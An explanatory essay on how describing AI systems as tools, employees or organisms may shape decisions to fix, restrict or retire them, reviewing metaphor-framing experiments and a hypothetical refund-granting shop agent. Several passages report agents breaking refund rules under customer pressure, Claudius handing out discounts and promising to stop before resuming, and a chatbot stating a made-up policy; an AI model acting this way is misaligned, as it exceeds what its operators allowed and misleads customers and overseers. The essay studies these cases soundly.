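# How calling AI systems tools, employees or organisms affects decisions to update, restrict or keep them

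## How a deployed model can be changed, and what each description suggests

After releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) system such as ChatGPT or Claude, the developer trains it further, rewrites its instructions, limits what it may do and eventually withdraws it in favour of a successor. People who make these decisions, or complain about them, tend to compare the system to something familiar. Many engineers see it as a product with bugs, some companies call it a digital colleague, and some AI researchers say they grow their models rather than build them.

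Calling an AI system a tool, an employee or an organism suggests what to do when something goes wrong, because people know roughly how to deal with a faulty product, a careless employee or a sick animal. They don't necessarily act on these suggestions. A company may withdraw a model because of how its staff think of it or because it costs too much to run, and the public announcement will often fit both explanations.

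In a hypothetical case, an online shoe shop uses an AI agent (a model that can operate other software as well as write replies) for customer service. The shop allows refunds within thirty days of delivery, paid to the card the customer used. In one week, the agent refunds sixty orders after that deadline, some to cards that aren't in the shop's records. The shop now has to decide what to do.

### What the shop is running

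The shop rents its model from another company. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same example, in which one company designs a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's AI. The report also distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

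A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds, so copying them copies the model. Training sets the weights by adjusting them whenever the model gets an example wrong. Nobody writes them by hand, so an engineer won't find a line in them that governs refunds.

People write much of what surrounds the weights by hand. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's first word. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which the company let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. According to the system prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the model was the owner of a vending machine and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Filters are separate programs that inspect what goes into the model or comes out of it, and block some of it. Permissions determine which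 actions the agent can take. In the shoe shop, the connected software includes a database of orders that the agent reads and a payment system that it can instruct to send money.

People can change each of these parts, but the costs differ widely. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so hardly anyone trains a system again from scratch to fix a fault. In practice, retraining means fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. It takes much less computing but a lot of human labour. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 on the computing to fine-tune its model DeepSeek-V3, not counting the cost of preparing the examples and testing the result.

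The table gives rough orders of magnitude for a model that runs on its developer's computers.

| Action | What it changes | Cost | Speed | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | The standing instructions | Almost nothing, apart from testing | Minutes | Yes, by restoring the old text |
| Add a filter or check | Software around the model | Engineering time, often an extra model call for each action | Days or weeks | Yes |
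| Restrict | Permissions, or who may use the system | Little money; the system does less | Minutes or hours | Yes |
| Retrain | The weights | From thousands of dollars to many millions | Days to months | Only with a stored copy of the old weights |
| Roll back | Which version runs | Little, if the old version is ready; its successor's improvements go too | Hours | Yes, while both versions exist |
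| Retire | General access | Users must move; the developer saves computing | Usually months of notice | Yes, while the weights exist |
| Preserve the weights | Nothing that users notice | Storage and security | At once | Yes, by deleting them |
| Delete the weights | Whether the model exists | Almost nothing | Minutes | No |

During the notice period before retirement, developers call a model deprecated, meaning that it still works but they no longer recommend it. If they keep the weights after retirement, users still can't use the model until someone loads it onto expensive chips again. Deletion is final because a second training run, even on the same data, would produce a somewhat different model. Full deletion also requires erasing every copy, which a developer can't realistically do after publishing the weights for download.

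Undoing a change does not reverse what happened in the meantime, including the sixty refunds. The shop can make only some of these changes itself. It can edit its prompt, remove permissions and repair its database the same day. The developer decides whether to roll back, retire or delete the model, and also controls most retraining, though some developers sell fine-tuning as a service.

### Three descriptions among many

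A metaphor describes one thing as another that it resembles in some way. A framing effect occurs when people judge the same facts differently because they are described differently. For instance, patients are more willing to agree to an operation when told that 90 in 100 people survive it than when told that 10 in 100 die.

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 metaphors for AI and what each emphasises to policymakers. It groups them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. Examples include "brain", "weapon", "mirror" and "pollutant". Calling AI a tool implies that people have no special relationship with it and that the open questions are about reliability and engineering. Calling it a product leads to procurement and safety rules,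 and calling it software draws attention to bugs. "Organism" draws attention to how behaviour comes about through development, evolution and mechanism. "Agent" raises the old problem of getting someone else to act in your interest, and "moral patient" raises the possibility that an AI has a welfare of its own.

The table has no row for "employee". The closest rows are "agent" and "labor substitute", and for the latter the policy question is retraining displaced workers.

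Maas's table records which arguments each comparison makes available, but does not measure how often anyone acts on them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, goes further and cites earlier work for the claim that metaphors influence policy preferences. This claim about framing effects needs experimental support.

Three descriptions matter most for decisions about a faulty or ageing model.

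The tool frame describes an AI system as a product or piece of software that people use and maintain. It suggests fixing the system with a patch, a targeted change that removes one fault without changing anything else, or recalling it in serious cases. Engineers use this frame by habit, and some scholars defend it on principle. Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, argues that describing AI as a rival or collaborator attributes agency to machines that they lack and weakens human control.

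The tool frame fits the system prompt, the filters and the database very well, since those are ordinary software. It fits the weights badly, because retraining aimed at one behaviour can unintentionally change others. It also fits badly when a government office rents a model, because the office can stop using the model but can't modify it as it could an ordinary tool. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), which examines what it calls the tool conception in public administration, points out that a handful of global providers supply most of these systems, that their inner workings are opaque and that responsibility is spread across several organisations.

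The employee frame describes the system as a worker or colleague with a role, a supervisor and responsibilities. It suggests feedback, supervision and, if those fail, dismissal. The frame comes naturally to businesses, a few of which list AI agents as staff. Anthropic presented its report on the AI agent that ran its office shop, nicknamed Claudius, as a performance review and concluded that the company would not hire Claudius for the job. The wording is partly a joke, but an agent does resemble a new hire in that it works from written instructions, deals with strangers and can spend the firm's money.

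A deployed model does not retain feedback the way an employee does. Customers had talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods. When an employee asked why it offered a staff discount when nearly every customer was staff, Claudius praised the question and later announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days. A person who did this would seem dishonest or very forgetful. But a conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so the model retains nothing from the feedback unless some record of it reaches its later instructions or notes.

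The organism frame describes an AI system as something grown, with traits that develop and can be lost, which suggests treating, containing or preserving it. The frame is accurate in that nobody wrote the weights and developers learn what a model does largely by watching it. But it can also hide decisions that people made. In *Agentic drift*, written for IBM Consulting, Mirza warns that agents "learn and evolve" after deployment, yet the causes he lists are updates to the underlying model, shifts in training data and changes in the business. People released that model update and could roll it back, whereas a vet can't restore an animal to an earlier version.

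None of the three descriptions dominates among the public. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 for the best metaphor for how AI works, and sorted nearly 12,000 answers into twenty groups. Tools made up 10%, level with brains and just ahead of search engines. Assistants and employees made up 8%, a share that rose over the period. Plants and other lifeforms made up 2%, animals another 2%, and 4% of people compared AI to a child. The survey does not show what respondents would do with a model that misbehaves.

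Maas holds that an analogy cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That may be fair for lawmaking, but it is too lenient for repairing a model, because engineers need the analogy only to predict which part to change, and one that predicts the wrong part has failed.

### Back to the refunds

At the Monday meeting, the head of software, who sees the agent as a product, wants a patch from the developer and last month's version until it arrives. The head of customer service, who sees the agent as a new hire, would write it a firm note about the thirty-day rule, have a supervisor approve its refunds for two weeks and get rid of it if nothing improves. A data scientist suspects that the model has grown an over-generous character. He proposes having it retrained, keeping it away from the payment system in the meantime and asking the developer to store the current weights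 so that someone can study them.

All of this is sensible, but nobody has asked yet which part failed. The way to find out is to rerun the sixty conversations from the logs, changing one part at a time.

Suppose the database was returning the date an order was last changed instead of its delivery date. Then the agent applied the right rule to the wrong date. Correcting the database would fix this, while retraining the model would take weeks and leave the error in place. Or suppose someone in marketing added a line to the system prompt telling the agent never to let a customer leave unhappy. Deleting that line would fix the problem in a minute.

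The third possibility is that the data are right and the prompt states the rule plainly, but the agent gives in to pressure from customers. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) tested almost exactly this case. A customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account that had not paid for the order, and threatened to complain when the agent cited the rules. Models as capable as Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the refund rule even though it was in their system prompt. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested agents more broadly on fifty simulated airline-service tasks, counting a task as a success only if the agent completed it in all four runs. With the company's policy in the system prompt, GPT 5.4 succeeded on about 46% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 72%.

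Those figures understate how well the models obey. On tasks where the right answer was a refusal, GPT 5.4 refused every time in 75% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 96%. Both did much worse on legitimate requests that required several steps. Still, a shop would lose money if its model granted one in twenty forbidden refunds, and firmer wording in the prompt would not reliably prevent this.

The cause here probably lies in the weights. Anthropic speculated that training Claude to be helpful had made it far too willing to grant requests such as discounts, and suggested stronger prompting in the near term and fine-tuning later. But the best place to stop a fault may not be where it arises. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from an organisation that works on software security, attributes the damage to giving an agent too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy, whatever made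 the model malfunction. It advises letting the downstream system, rather than the model, decide whether an action is allowed. The shop's payment system would then reject any refund on an order more than thirty days past delivery, or to a card that does not match, however persuasive the customer was.

In tests, adding a check has changed what an agent does without changing the model's weights. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, adding a check against the order record led the agent to decline the PayPal refund and pass the case to a human. In a worked example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), the check stops a refund to the wrong credit card, the agent explains the rule, and the customer accepts a refund to the gift card that paid for the order.

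Checks can also block legitimate changes. When Kang and colleagues tried an earlier system of fixed code guards with Sonnet 4.6, it refused every forbidden request but cut success on legitimate changes from 50% of tasks to 19%. Code can compare two card numbers but can't easily tell whether a customer agreed to a booking after hearing the full price. The researchers' remedy, a second model that reads the whole conversation before each change, raised overall success by 6 to 12 percentage points but required one more model call per change. The sample is small, and the gain could be due to chance for some of the models, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the pooled result. Better code also helps. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), false alarms fell from 11.3% of correct actions to 1.4% when the program that writes the checks was shown a few of the apparent violations it had flagged, along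 with the records behind them.

The head of customer service wanted a supervisor. If that supervisor is a person, OWASP agrees with her, and recommends human approval for high-impact actions. The evidence for using another AI agent is less encouraging. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how, in the second phase of its shop experiment, the company gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared its blind spots, which is easier to predict if they are described as two copies of a program than as a manager and a shop assistant. Anthropic gave more credit to set procedures, better tools and better prompts than to Cash, but nobody can say how much each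 change contributed, because the company had also moved to newer models and its staff had grown tired of haggling.

The right part to fix depends on what the agent can do. According to Fortune, Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. The airline needed a check on the chatbot's answers, or a chatbot that could only repeat the real policy. A lock on the payment system would not have prevented the damage, because the false statements themselves caused it.

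### Cause, justification or label

If the shop stops letting the agent issue refunds and tells customers it has put its "digital colleague" on probation, the description could relate to the decision in three ways.

The word "probation" may have caused the managers' decision. If so, they thought of the model as a colleague, and supervised it more closely as they would a colleague who makes mistakes. Had they thought of it as software, they would have rolled back to last month's version. The word may instead have justified a decision already made, since the finance director had ordered a stop to the losses and "probation" made the order easier to explain to staff and customers. Or it may have been only a label that someone typed into a notice and that had no effect.

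Writers on metaphor easily move between saying that a metaphor caused a decision and saying that it helped justify one. According to the Institute for Law & AI's review, the American military's habit of treating the internet as a "space", a domain of conflict like land and sea, had strong institutional consequences and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, summarising the same passage, reports that the rhetoric helped justify the new command. Generals who already wanted the command may have only used the word to justify it, or the command might not have been created without the word.

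Experiments can show whether a description caused a decision or merely accompanied it, because a researcher can hold the facts fixed and change only the description. Real decisions seldom allow this, and companies seldom publish records of how they decided, so the remaining evidence is circumstantial. A description that first appears in a press release after the decision did not cause it. A description also explains little if running costs, a legal duty, angry users or a technical limit would have led to the same choice anyway. The evidence that a description caused a decision is strongest when the people deciding used it beforehand and rejected an affordable, lawful alternative for a reason that makes sense only under that description.

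## Experiments on whether a metaphor changes a policy choice

The best-known psychological experiments on whether a metaphor changes a choice concern crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The figures were the same in both versions, including a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 in three years. Each reader then wrote down what Addison should do.

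Beforehand, the two psychologists had asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a literal virus or wild beast. Those who imagined a virus all wanted to trace its source and stop it spreading, while those who imagined a beast all wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. If people carry these remedies over to crime, readers of the virus version should ask for better schools and more jobs, and readers of the beast version for more police and longer sentences.

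The metaphor changed students' proposals to a fair extent. In the first experiment, 485 students at two Californian universities read a report that called crime either a beast or a virus and then proposed a response. Two coders who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement and reform. Among students who read the beast version, 74% proposed enforcement and 26% reform, compared with 56% and 44% among those who read the virus version. When the psychologists asked students to underline the part of the report that had most influenced them, only 15 (3%) picked the metaphor. Nearly everyone else underlined the crime figures.

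### How little it took

For the second experiment, the psychologists rewrote the report so that the two versions differed by a single word, "beast" or "virus", in the opening sentence. They analysed answers from 253 Americans recruited online. Enforcement was favoured by 71% of people who read the "beast" version and 54% of those who read the "virus" version. Many people had asked for more police, which could mean more arrests or more officers talking to teenagers, so the psychologists also asked what a police officer's role was. When they used those replies to sort the ambiguous answers, the figures became 59% and 37%, widening the gap from 17 to 22 percentage points.

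The word "beast" apparently has to describe the problem to affect people's answers. To test whether the word alone was enough, by bringing hunting and cages to mind, the psychologists had 236 people think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that called crime neither. The two groups answered almost identically, with 64% and 65% choosing enforcement.

The last two experiments are the most relevant to investigating a fault, because people chose which of four subjects to look into first (schools, the economy, the police or prisons) instead of proposing a solution. Of those who had read about crime as a beast, 40% picked the police or prisons, against 22% of those who had read about it as a virus. When the psychologists moved the metaphor from the first sentence of the report to the last, the effect disappeared: 31% of the beast group picked the police or prisons, against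 36% of the virus group, a difference that could easily be chance. They concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people take in the facts that follow, so it has little effect on people who have already read them.

In a 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the same psychologists had people choose from a list of policies instead of proposing their own. The metaphor still affected their choices, even among people who could not remember it.

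### A failed replication and a dispute about neighbourhood watch

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, thought the design did not rule out enough other explanations. The report on Addison was full of other metaphors. The city had been "in good shape", its "defense systems" had weakened and it had "succumbed" to crime. These phrases fit an animal attack about as well as an infection. Nobody had tested a neutral version of the report or asked people for their views before they read it.

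Steen and colleagues added a version that used the plain word "problem" instead of "beast" or "virus", and a second text without the supporting metaphors. In their first two experiments, one in Dutch and one in English, people ranked five policies before and after reading. The researchers dropped the earlier ranking from the third experiment, in case it had influenced people's later answers. They then repeated the third experiment with 1,026 people, having calculated that they needed at least 967 to detect a small effect reliably.

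None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever word the report used. Their earlier views mattered far more. People who had ranked an enforcement policy first before reading had about 7 times the odds of doing so afterwards in the Dutch experiment, and about 14 times in the American one.

In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that their critics had misclassified one of the five policies, which was to develop neighbourhood watch programmes and do more community outreach. Both teams had treated it as enforcement. People in an earlier survey had rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). By 2014, a new sample rated it 37, and people matched it more readily with the virus metaphor than with the beast metaphor. Thibodeau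 and Boroditsky suggested that public debate about race and policing in 2013 and 2014 might explain the change.

The result depends on how neighbourhood watch is classified, because it was the only one of the five policies on which the two groups clearly differed. Thibodeau and Boroditsky pooled the relevant part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own, 876 people in all. Virus readers chose neighbourhood watch 32% of the time and beast readers 20%. If it counts as enforcement, virus readers chose enforcement more often than beast readers, the opposite of the original finding. Counting it as reform gives a result in line with the original finding, with 34.0% of beast readers choosing enforcement against 29.6% of virus readers.

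The reply is only partly convincing. The old rating came from 35 people, so opinion may have changed less than the two numbers suggest, and the original coding may have been unreliable from the start. The evidence for the recovered effect is also weak. The effect is statistically significant in a model that adjusts for age, sex and politics, adjustments selected by an algorithm. In a plain comparison of the two percentages, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six. But the difference over neighbourhood watch is too large to dismiss, and it does not depend on how the policy is classified. The metaphor seems to have moved people towards community outreach, whether or not the theory predicted that shift.

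Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran a cleaner test on 521 people, who could choose only between more street patrols and better schools. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read that crime was a beast and 53.4% of those who read that it was a virus. They counted this as a success because more than half of all answers matched the metaphor, with patrols matching the beast and schools the virus. Comparing the two groups gives a weaker result, since a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in twelve if the metaphor had no effect.

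The table gives the share of each group that favoured enforcement. For Steen and colleagues, the figures are based on first choices after reading, count neighbourhood watch as enforcement, and combine both versions of the text.

| Experiment | People analysed | Beast | Virus | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, students | 455 | 74% | 56% | – |
| Same, one word changed | 246 | 71% | 54% | – |
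| Same, choosing what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% | – |
| Same, metaphor in last sentence | 172 | 31% | 36% | – |
| Steen and colleagues, Dutch | 253 | 79% | 84% | 77% |
| Same, American | 259 | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| Same, no ranking beforehand | 252 | 60% | 58% | 56% |
| Same, large sample | 1,026 | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two options | 521 | 61% | 53% | – |

Experiments since 2011 have found a considerably smaller effect. Measured by Cohen's *w*, on which 0.1 conventionally counts as small and 0.3 as medium, the effect was 0.17 and 0.15 in the 2013 experiments and 0.09 in the two-option test. In 2011, the psychologists had written that a single metaphor could divide people more than party politics does. In the two-option test, the metaphor shifted choices by about 8 percentage points, while Republicans and Democrats were 22 points apart. A small effect probably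 exists, at least for some wordings and some choices, but the later experiments give little support to the claim that a metaphor can transform public opinion on crime.

The two teams also disagreed about what a neutral description would be. Thibodeau and Boroditsky objected that "problem" differs from "beast" and "virus" in how vivid and alarming it is, not only in being literal. The same difficulty arises with AI. Calling a model "software" suggests that someone can find the faulty line of code and correct it, so an experimenter who compares "software" with "digital colleague" might mistake it for a neutral condition.

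Reviews of the wider literature give some reason to think that crime reports are a mild test. In their meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others), *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, Brugman, Burgers and Vis point out that earlier overviews mostly covered experiments that varied individual words. An organisation that lists an AI agent on its staff chart, gives it a manager and reviews its performance is applying the whole concept of an employee, and repeating it daily. A systematic review, *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), compared experiments with analyses of real political language and found that metaphors in real language were typically more negative and more extreme. So we can't infer from a weak result for one changed word in a paragraph whether sustained or heated language has a weak or strong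 effect.

### Describing an AI system as a toddler

In the crime experiments, the metaphor suggested a remedy. In experiments on AI, the description instead changed what people expected of a system and therefore how they judged it.

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to plan a trip from Montreal with a chatbot. The researchers first told four groups that the bot was "modeled after" a certain kind of person, and gave a fifth group no metaphor. They chose the metaphors using other people's ratings of warmth and competence: a "trained professional travel assistant" (high on both), an "inexperienced teenager" (low on both), a "shrewd travel executive" (competent but cold) and a "toddler" (warm but incompetent).

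The researchers hired five customer-support workers to play the chatbot, gave them a database of hotels and flights, and trained them to answer in the same neutral way. The workers didn't know which metaphor a participant had seen, and switched between conditions at random. This kept performance roughly constant. If they had used a real chatbot of 2020, its particular mistakes might have made one metaphor look more fitting than another, and the researchers would have learned little about better systems. With human-level answers, a high-competence description also could not fail simply because the chatbot was bad at its job. The researchers excluded thirteen participants who suspected they were talking to a human, which left 140 in this first study.

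Before use, people expected the toddler and the teenager to be harder to use than the executive and the professional. Afterwards, they rated the toddler and the teenager as easier to use (4.02 out of 5 against 3.58) and were more willing to keep using them (4.25 against 3.42).

Two theories had predicted opposite results. According to assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so a bot with an impressive description should get better reviews. According to contrast theory, people judge a bot by the difference between what they expected and what they got. The results for competence matched contrast theory. People are pleasantly surprised when a bot described as a toddler can compare hotel packages in Berlin, but they expect this of a bot described as a travel executive and are less forgiving of its mistakes.

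In a second study, the researchers tested intermediate descriptions, such as "middle schooler" and "recent graduate", and people's willingness to keep using the system fell quickly as the description implied more competence. But when people in a third study were asked which system they would like to try in the first place, they preferred the ones that sounded competent and warm. A low-competence description such as "toddler" is therefore not always the best choice for developers, because descriptions that imply more competence attract users, even though they also make those users harder to please.

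The first study had only 56 people in each half of the comparison, and they stated their intentions after about 15 minutes. None of the metaphors was a tool or an organism in the sense relevant to repair, though "trained professional travel assistant" comes close to the employee frame. Khadpe and colleagues also compared their results with real products, including Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft discontinued after users provoked it into anti-social exchanges. Microsoft had described Tay as an "AI that's got no chill". It described Xiaoice, a sister product built on the same underlying technology, as an "empathetic ear", and Xiaoice gained millions of users. The researchers concede that the descriptions can't fully explain the different outcomes, and they may explain little, since the two chatbots served different publics on different platforms.

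In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) found that describing an AI as a tool or as an agent also affected how people divided credit and responsibility for an artwork. These descriptions are closer to the tool and employee frames than toddlers and executives are. The effect could matter after a fault, because people tend to ask whoever they blame to put things right. The shoe shop's managers may rewrite the agent's instructions if they blame the agent, or ask who edited the prompt if they blame the marketing department. But the experiment was about art, and its participants had no fault to repair.

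Cheng and colleagues asked thousands of Americans for their own metaphors for AI. Their survey has a much larger sample but offers weaker evidence about cause. The researchers also measured how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. The metaphors, together with the warmth, competence and human likeness that software detected in them, accounted for about 21% of the variation in trust and 18% in willingness to use AI. "God", "brain" and "thief" were the most informative metaphors, and people who called AI a thief trusted it less.

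These figures measure only association. Calling AI a thief may make someone distrust it, but it's at least as likely that someone who already distrusts AI, such as an illustrator who thinks AI companies took her drawings, picks the word that fits. Cheng and colleagues cite the beast and virus research as a demonstration that metaphors can unconsciously change behaviour. That is too confident, given the results when others repeated the research, and the experiments recorded only participants' opinions, not their behaviour.

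### From an opinion to a repair

It isn't obvious how describing an AI system as an employee would affect a decision about a faulty model, even if the small effect on crime policy is real and the description shifts opinion about the system by a similar 5 or 8 percentage points.

Participants in the 2011 online experiments earned $1.60 for five or six minutes, and those who voted to put more police on the streets of Addison didn't have to pay for them or answer for whether crime fell. An engineer who recommends retraining has to justify the cost and answer for any new faults. The remedies also differ so much in cost that a slight preference for one will often make no difference. Adding a check to the payment system costs much less than retraining the model, so the shoe shop's data scientist would need to believe very strongly that the model had an over-generous character to choose retraining.

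An engineer can also find out whether the metaphor is wrong. Readers of the Addison report had only one paragraph and couldn't find out why crime was rising, so they had to supply an explanation themselves. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* mentions the hypothesis that a metaphor affects people only when they need it to understand the subject, which would fit this difference. If so, descriptions of AI should influence the public more than they influence specialists, and perhaps more than "beast" or "virus" influences people who have heard about crime all their lives. But the evidence on expertise is mixed. Steen and colleagues cite some research in which framing worked best on people who knew little about politics, and some in which it worked only on people who knew a certain amount.

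For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. The descriptions of AI they collected ranged from a conventional software tool to a humanlike coworker or companion. Professionals used these descriptions to deal with practical difficulties such as keeping up with new information, talking to people outside their field and deciding who was responsible for AI's effects on society. The study doesn't show that a professional who says "coworker" would repair a model differently from one who says "tool", because the researchers examined how people make sense of AI and did not test their decisions.

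If a description influences a repair, it probably does so early. The metaphor affected which part of Addison's problem people wanted to investigate, but only when they read it before the facts. A manager who hears that "the new colleague has been handing out money" may start with the agent's instructions, while one who hears about "a bug in the refund software" may start with the database. Both will find the right answer if they keep looking. But people under pressure often stop at the first plausible cause, and if the prompt contains a vague sentence, somebody will probably rewrite it and treat the problem as solved. The description probably matters less to an engineer who has already rerun the sixty conversations, because, like the readers who saw the metaphor last, the engineer already has the facts.

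Descriptions can also affect updates through users. Companies rely on ratings and complaints to decide which faults to address, and Khadpe and colleagues found that users rate identical service differently depending on how the system is described. A company that advertises an expert may therefore hear more complaints than one that advertises a beginner, and fix more faults, even if its engineers never consider the description and nobody involved believes the system is an expert. The effect may not last beyond a single conversation, since users who deal with a system every week learn what it can do.

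A direct test would give engineers the same logs, the same fault and a fixed budget, vary only the paperwork's description of the system (a product, a colleague or something the company had grown), and record what they repaired. Experiments so far have measured opinions about crime, satisfaction with a travel bot and credit for an artwork, which are fairly remote from repair decisions. An experiment in which managers reviewed the work of an "AI employee" is closer, since checking work is part of their job.

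Asking people why they made a decision can't replace such a test. In the Addison study, hardly anyone named the metaphor as an influence, and excluding the few who did didn't change the results. So if the metaphor did influence these people, most of them were sincerely mistaken about their reasons. A company that says it restricted a model purely because of cost may be sincerely mistaken too. But its explanation isn't evidence that a metaphor influenced the decision, and cost may well have been the reason.

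## Managers who reviewed the work of an "AI employee"

Some companies now give AI agents names, job titles and managers. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, quote a senior executive at a logistics company who called one agent "technically an equivalent peer on your team", with a job description and performance targets. Wiles is a professor at Boston University, and her co-authors work for Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their company's leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on an organisation chart or a similar chart.

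Such agents are probably less common in business as a whole. The researchers recruited through a firm that finds professionals for paid research, and about four in five of the managers already used AI language models every week. Some companies also describe AI as both a teammate and a tool. Among managers whose companies list agents on a chart, 51% said the company presents AI as a teammate and 76% said it presents AI as a tool.

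To illustrate the practice, the researchers invented an agent called Heath Ledger. It reads invoices, matches them to orders, schedules routine payments and gets a monthly performance review, but a manager has to approve each payment before it goes out. The technology is often the same as in an agent that one person runs from a laptop, but the company gives an "AI employee" a standing role and some authority.

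Leaders call AI systems employees because they hope AI will seem less foreign to their staff, or because they want to show investors and customers how ambitious they are, according to Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who include Wiles. These reasons have little to do with repairing the systems. Using the label can also backfire. In July 2024, Lattice, which sells software for managing staff, announced that it would be the first company to give AI workers official employee records. According to Every, Lattice's chief executive said the company would onboard these "employees", train them and set them goals. Lattice withdrew the plan after a public backlash. Critics objected to the records, which Lattice could drop without anyone having to change a model.

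### Three authors for the same documents

Wiles and colleagues tested whether describing an AI system as an employee changes how carefully managers check its work. They gave each manager five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review as many as possible. Managers in human resources checked job descriptions, and those in finance checked budgets. After the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, 813 managers remained.

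Everyone reviewed the same documents but read one of three introductions, assigned at random. One group (261 people) read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool they had recently started using. Another (274) read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to them for six months and appeared on their department's organization chart. The remaining 278 read the same about Alex, a human employee.

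The researchers gave each review an F1 score, which combines recall, the share of the planted errors that the manager caught, and precision, the share of the manager's flags that pointed to real errors. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a low score on either lowers F1. A manager who catches four of ten errors and also flags one harmless sentence has a recall of 40%, a precision of 80% and an F1 score of 53%.

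The managers could also ask for someone else to review the documents. When asking did not affect their reward, 97% of the tool group asked. The researchers then changed the rules so that managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Under these rules, only 46% of the tool group asked. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their leadership and the AI system.

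Across all 813 managers, calling the author an AI employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Average accuracy was about 48% under all three descriptions. This may be partly because many managers paid little attention to the introduction, since nearly a quarter of the tool group later named the wrong author. Still, these averages give a company no reason to expect worse reviews if it starts calling its software an employee.

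The results looked different when Wiles and colleagues separated managers by whether their company already lists AI agents on a chart. The table shows how many points the AI-employee description added or removed compared with the tool description.

| Outcome | Tool group, all companies | Effect, all companies | Effect, no agents on chart | Effect, agents on chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1) | 48% | −0.3 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
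| Asked for further review at a price | 46% | +2.2 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Responsibility given to oneself | 59% | −1.5 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Responsibility given to the AI system | 14% | +3.1 | +1.7 | +8.4 |
| Would invest in the AI rather than hire | 88% | +0.5 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Willing to coach the author of the drafts | 84% | +2.7 | +1.9 | +5.5 |

At companies that list AI agents on their org charts, managers who thought they were checking the work of an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 did a worse job, asked for help more often and considered themselves less responsible. Managers who thought they were checking a human employee's work showed no similar effect, so the word "employee" can't fully explain the result.

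Wiles, quoted in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, explains that someone who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks she made it herself, but if everyone calls the spreadsheet Steve, she may come to think that Steve made it. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one company in the study has an agent called Kevin, and that when something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

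### How much the subgroup can bear

The draft doesn't give the size of this subgroup. If 23% of the 813 managers came from companies with agents on a chart, as in the survey, the subgroup had about 187 people, or roughly 60 per description. Only 713 people submitted a review that the researchers could score, so the same estimate gives about 55 per description for the accuracy results.

That is a small sample for a measure that varies so much between managers. Given the published margins of error, the true drop in accuracy could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 points, and the rise in requests for review anywhere from 8 to 36. The evidence is stronger for the rise in requests than for the drop in accuracy. If the description had the same effect at both kinds of company, chance would produce a difference as large as the observed one less than one time in 200 for requests, about one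 time in 30 for accuracy and about one time in 15 for responsibility.

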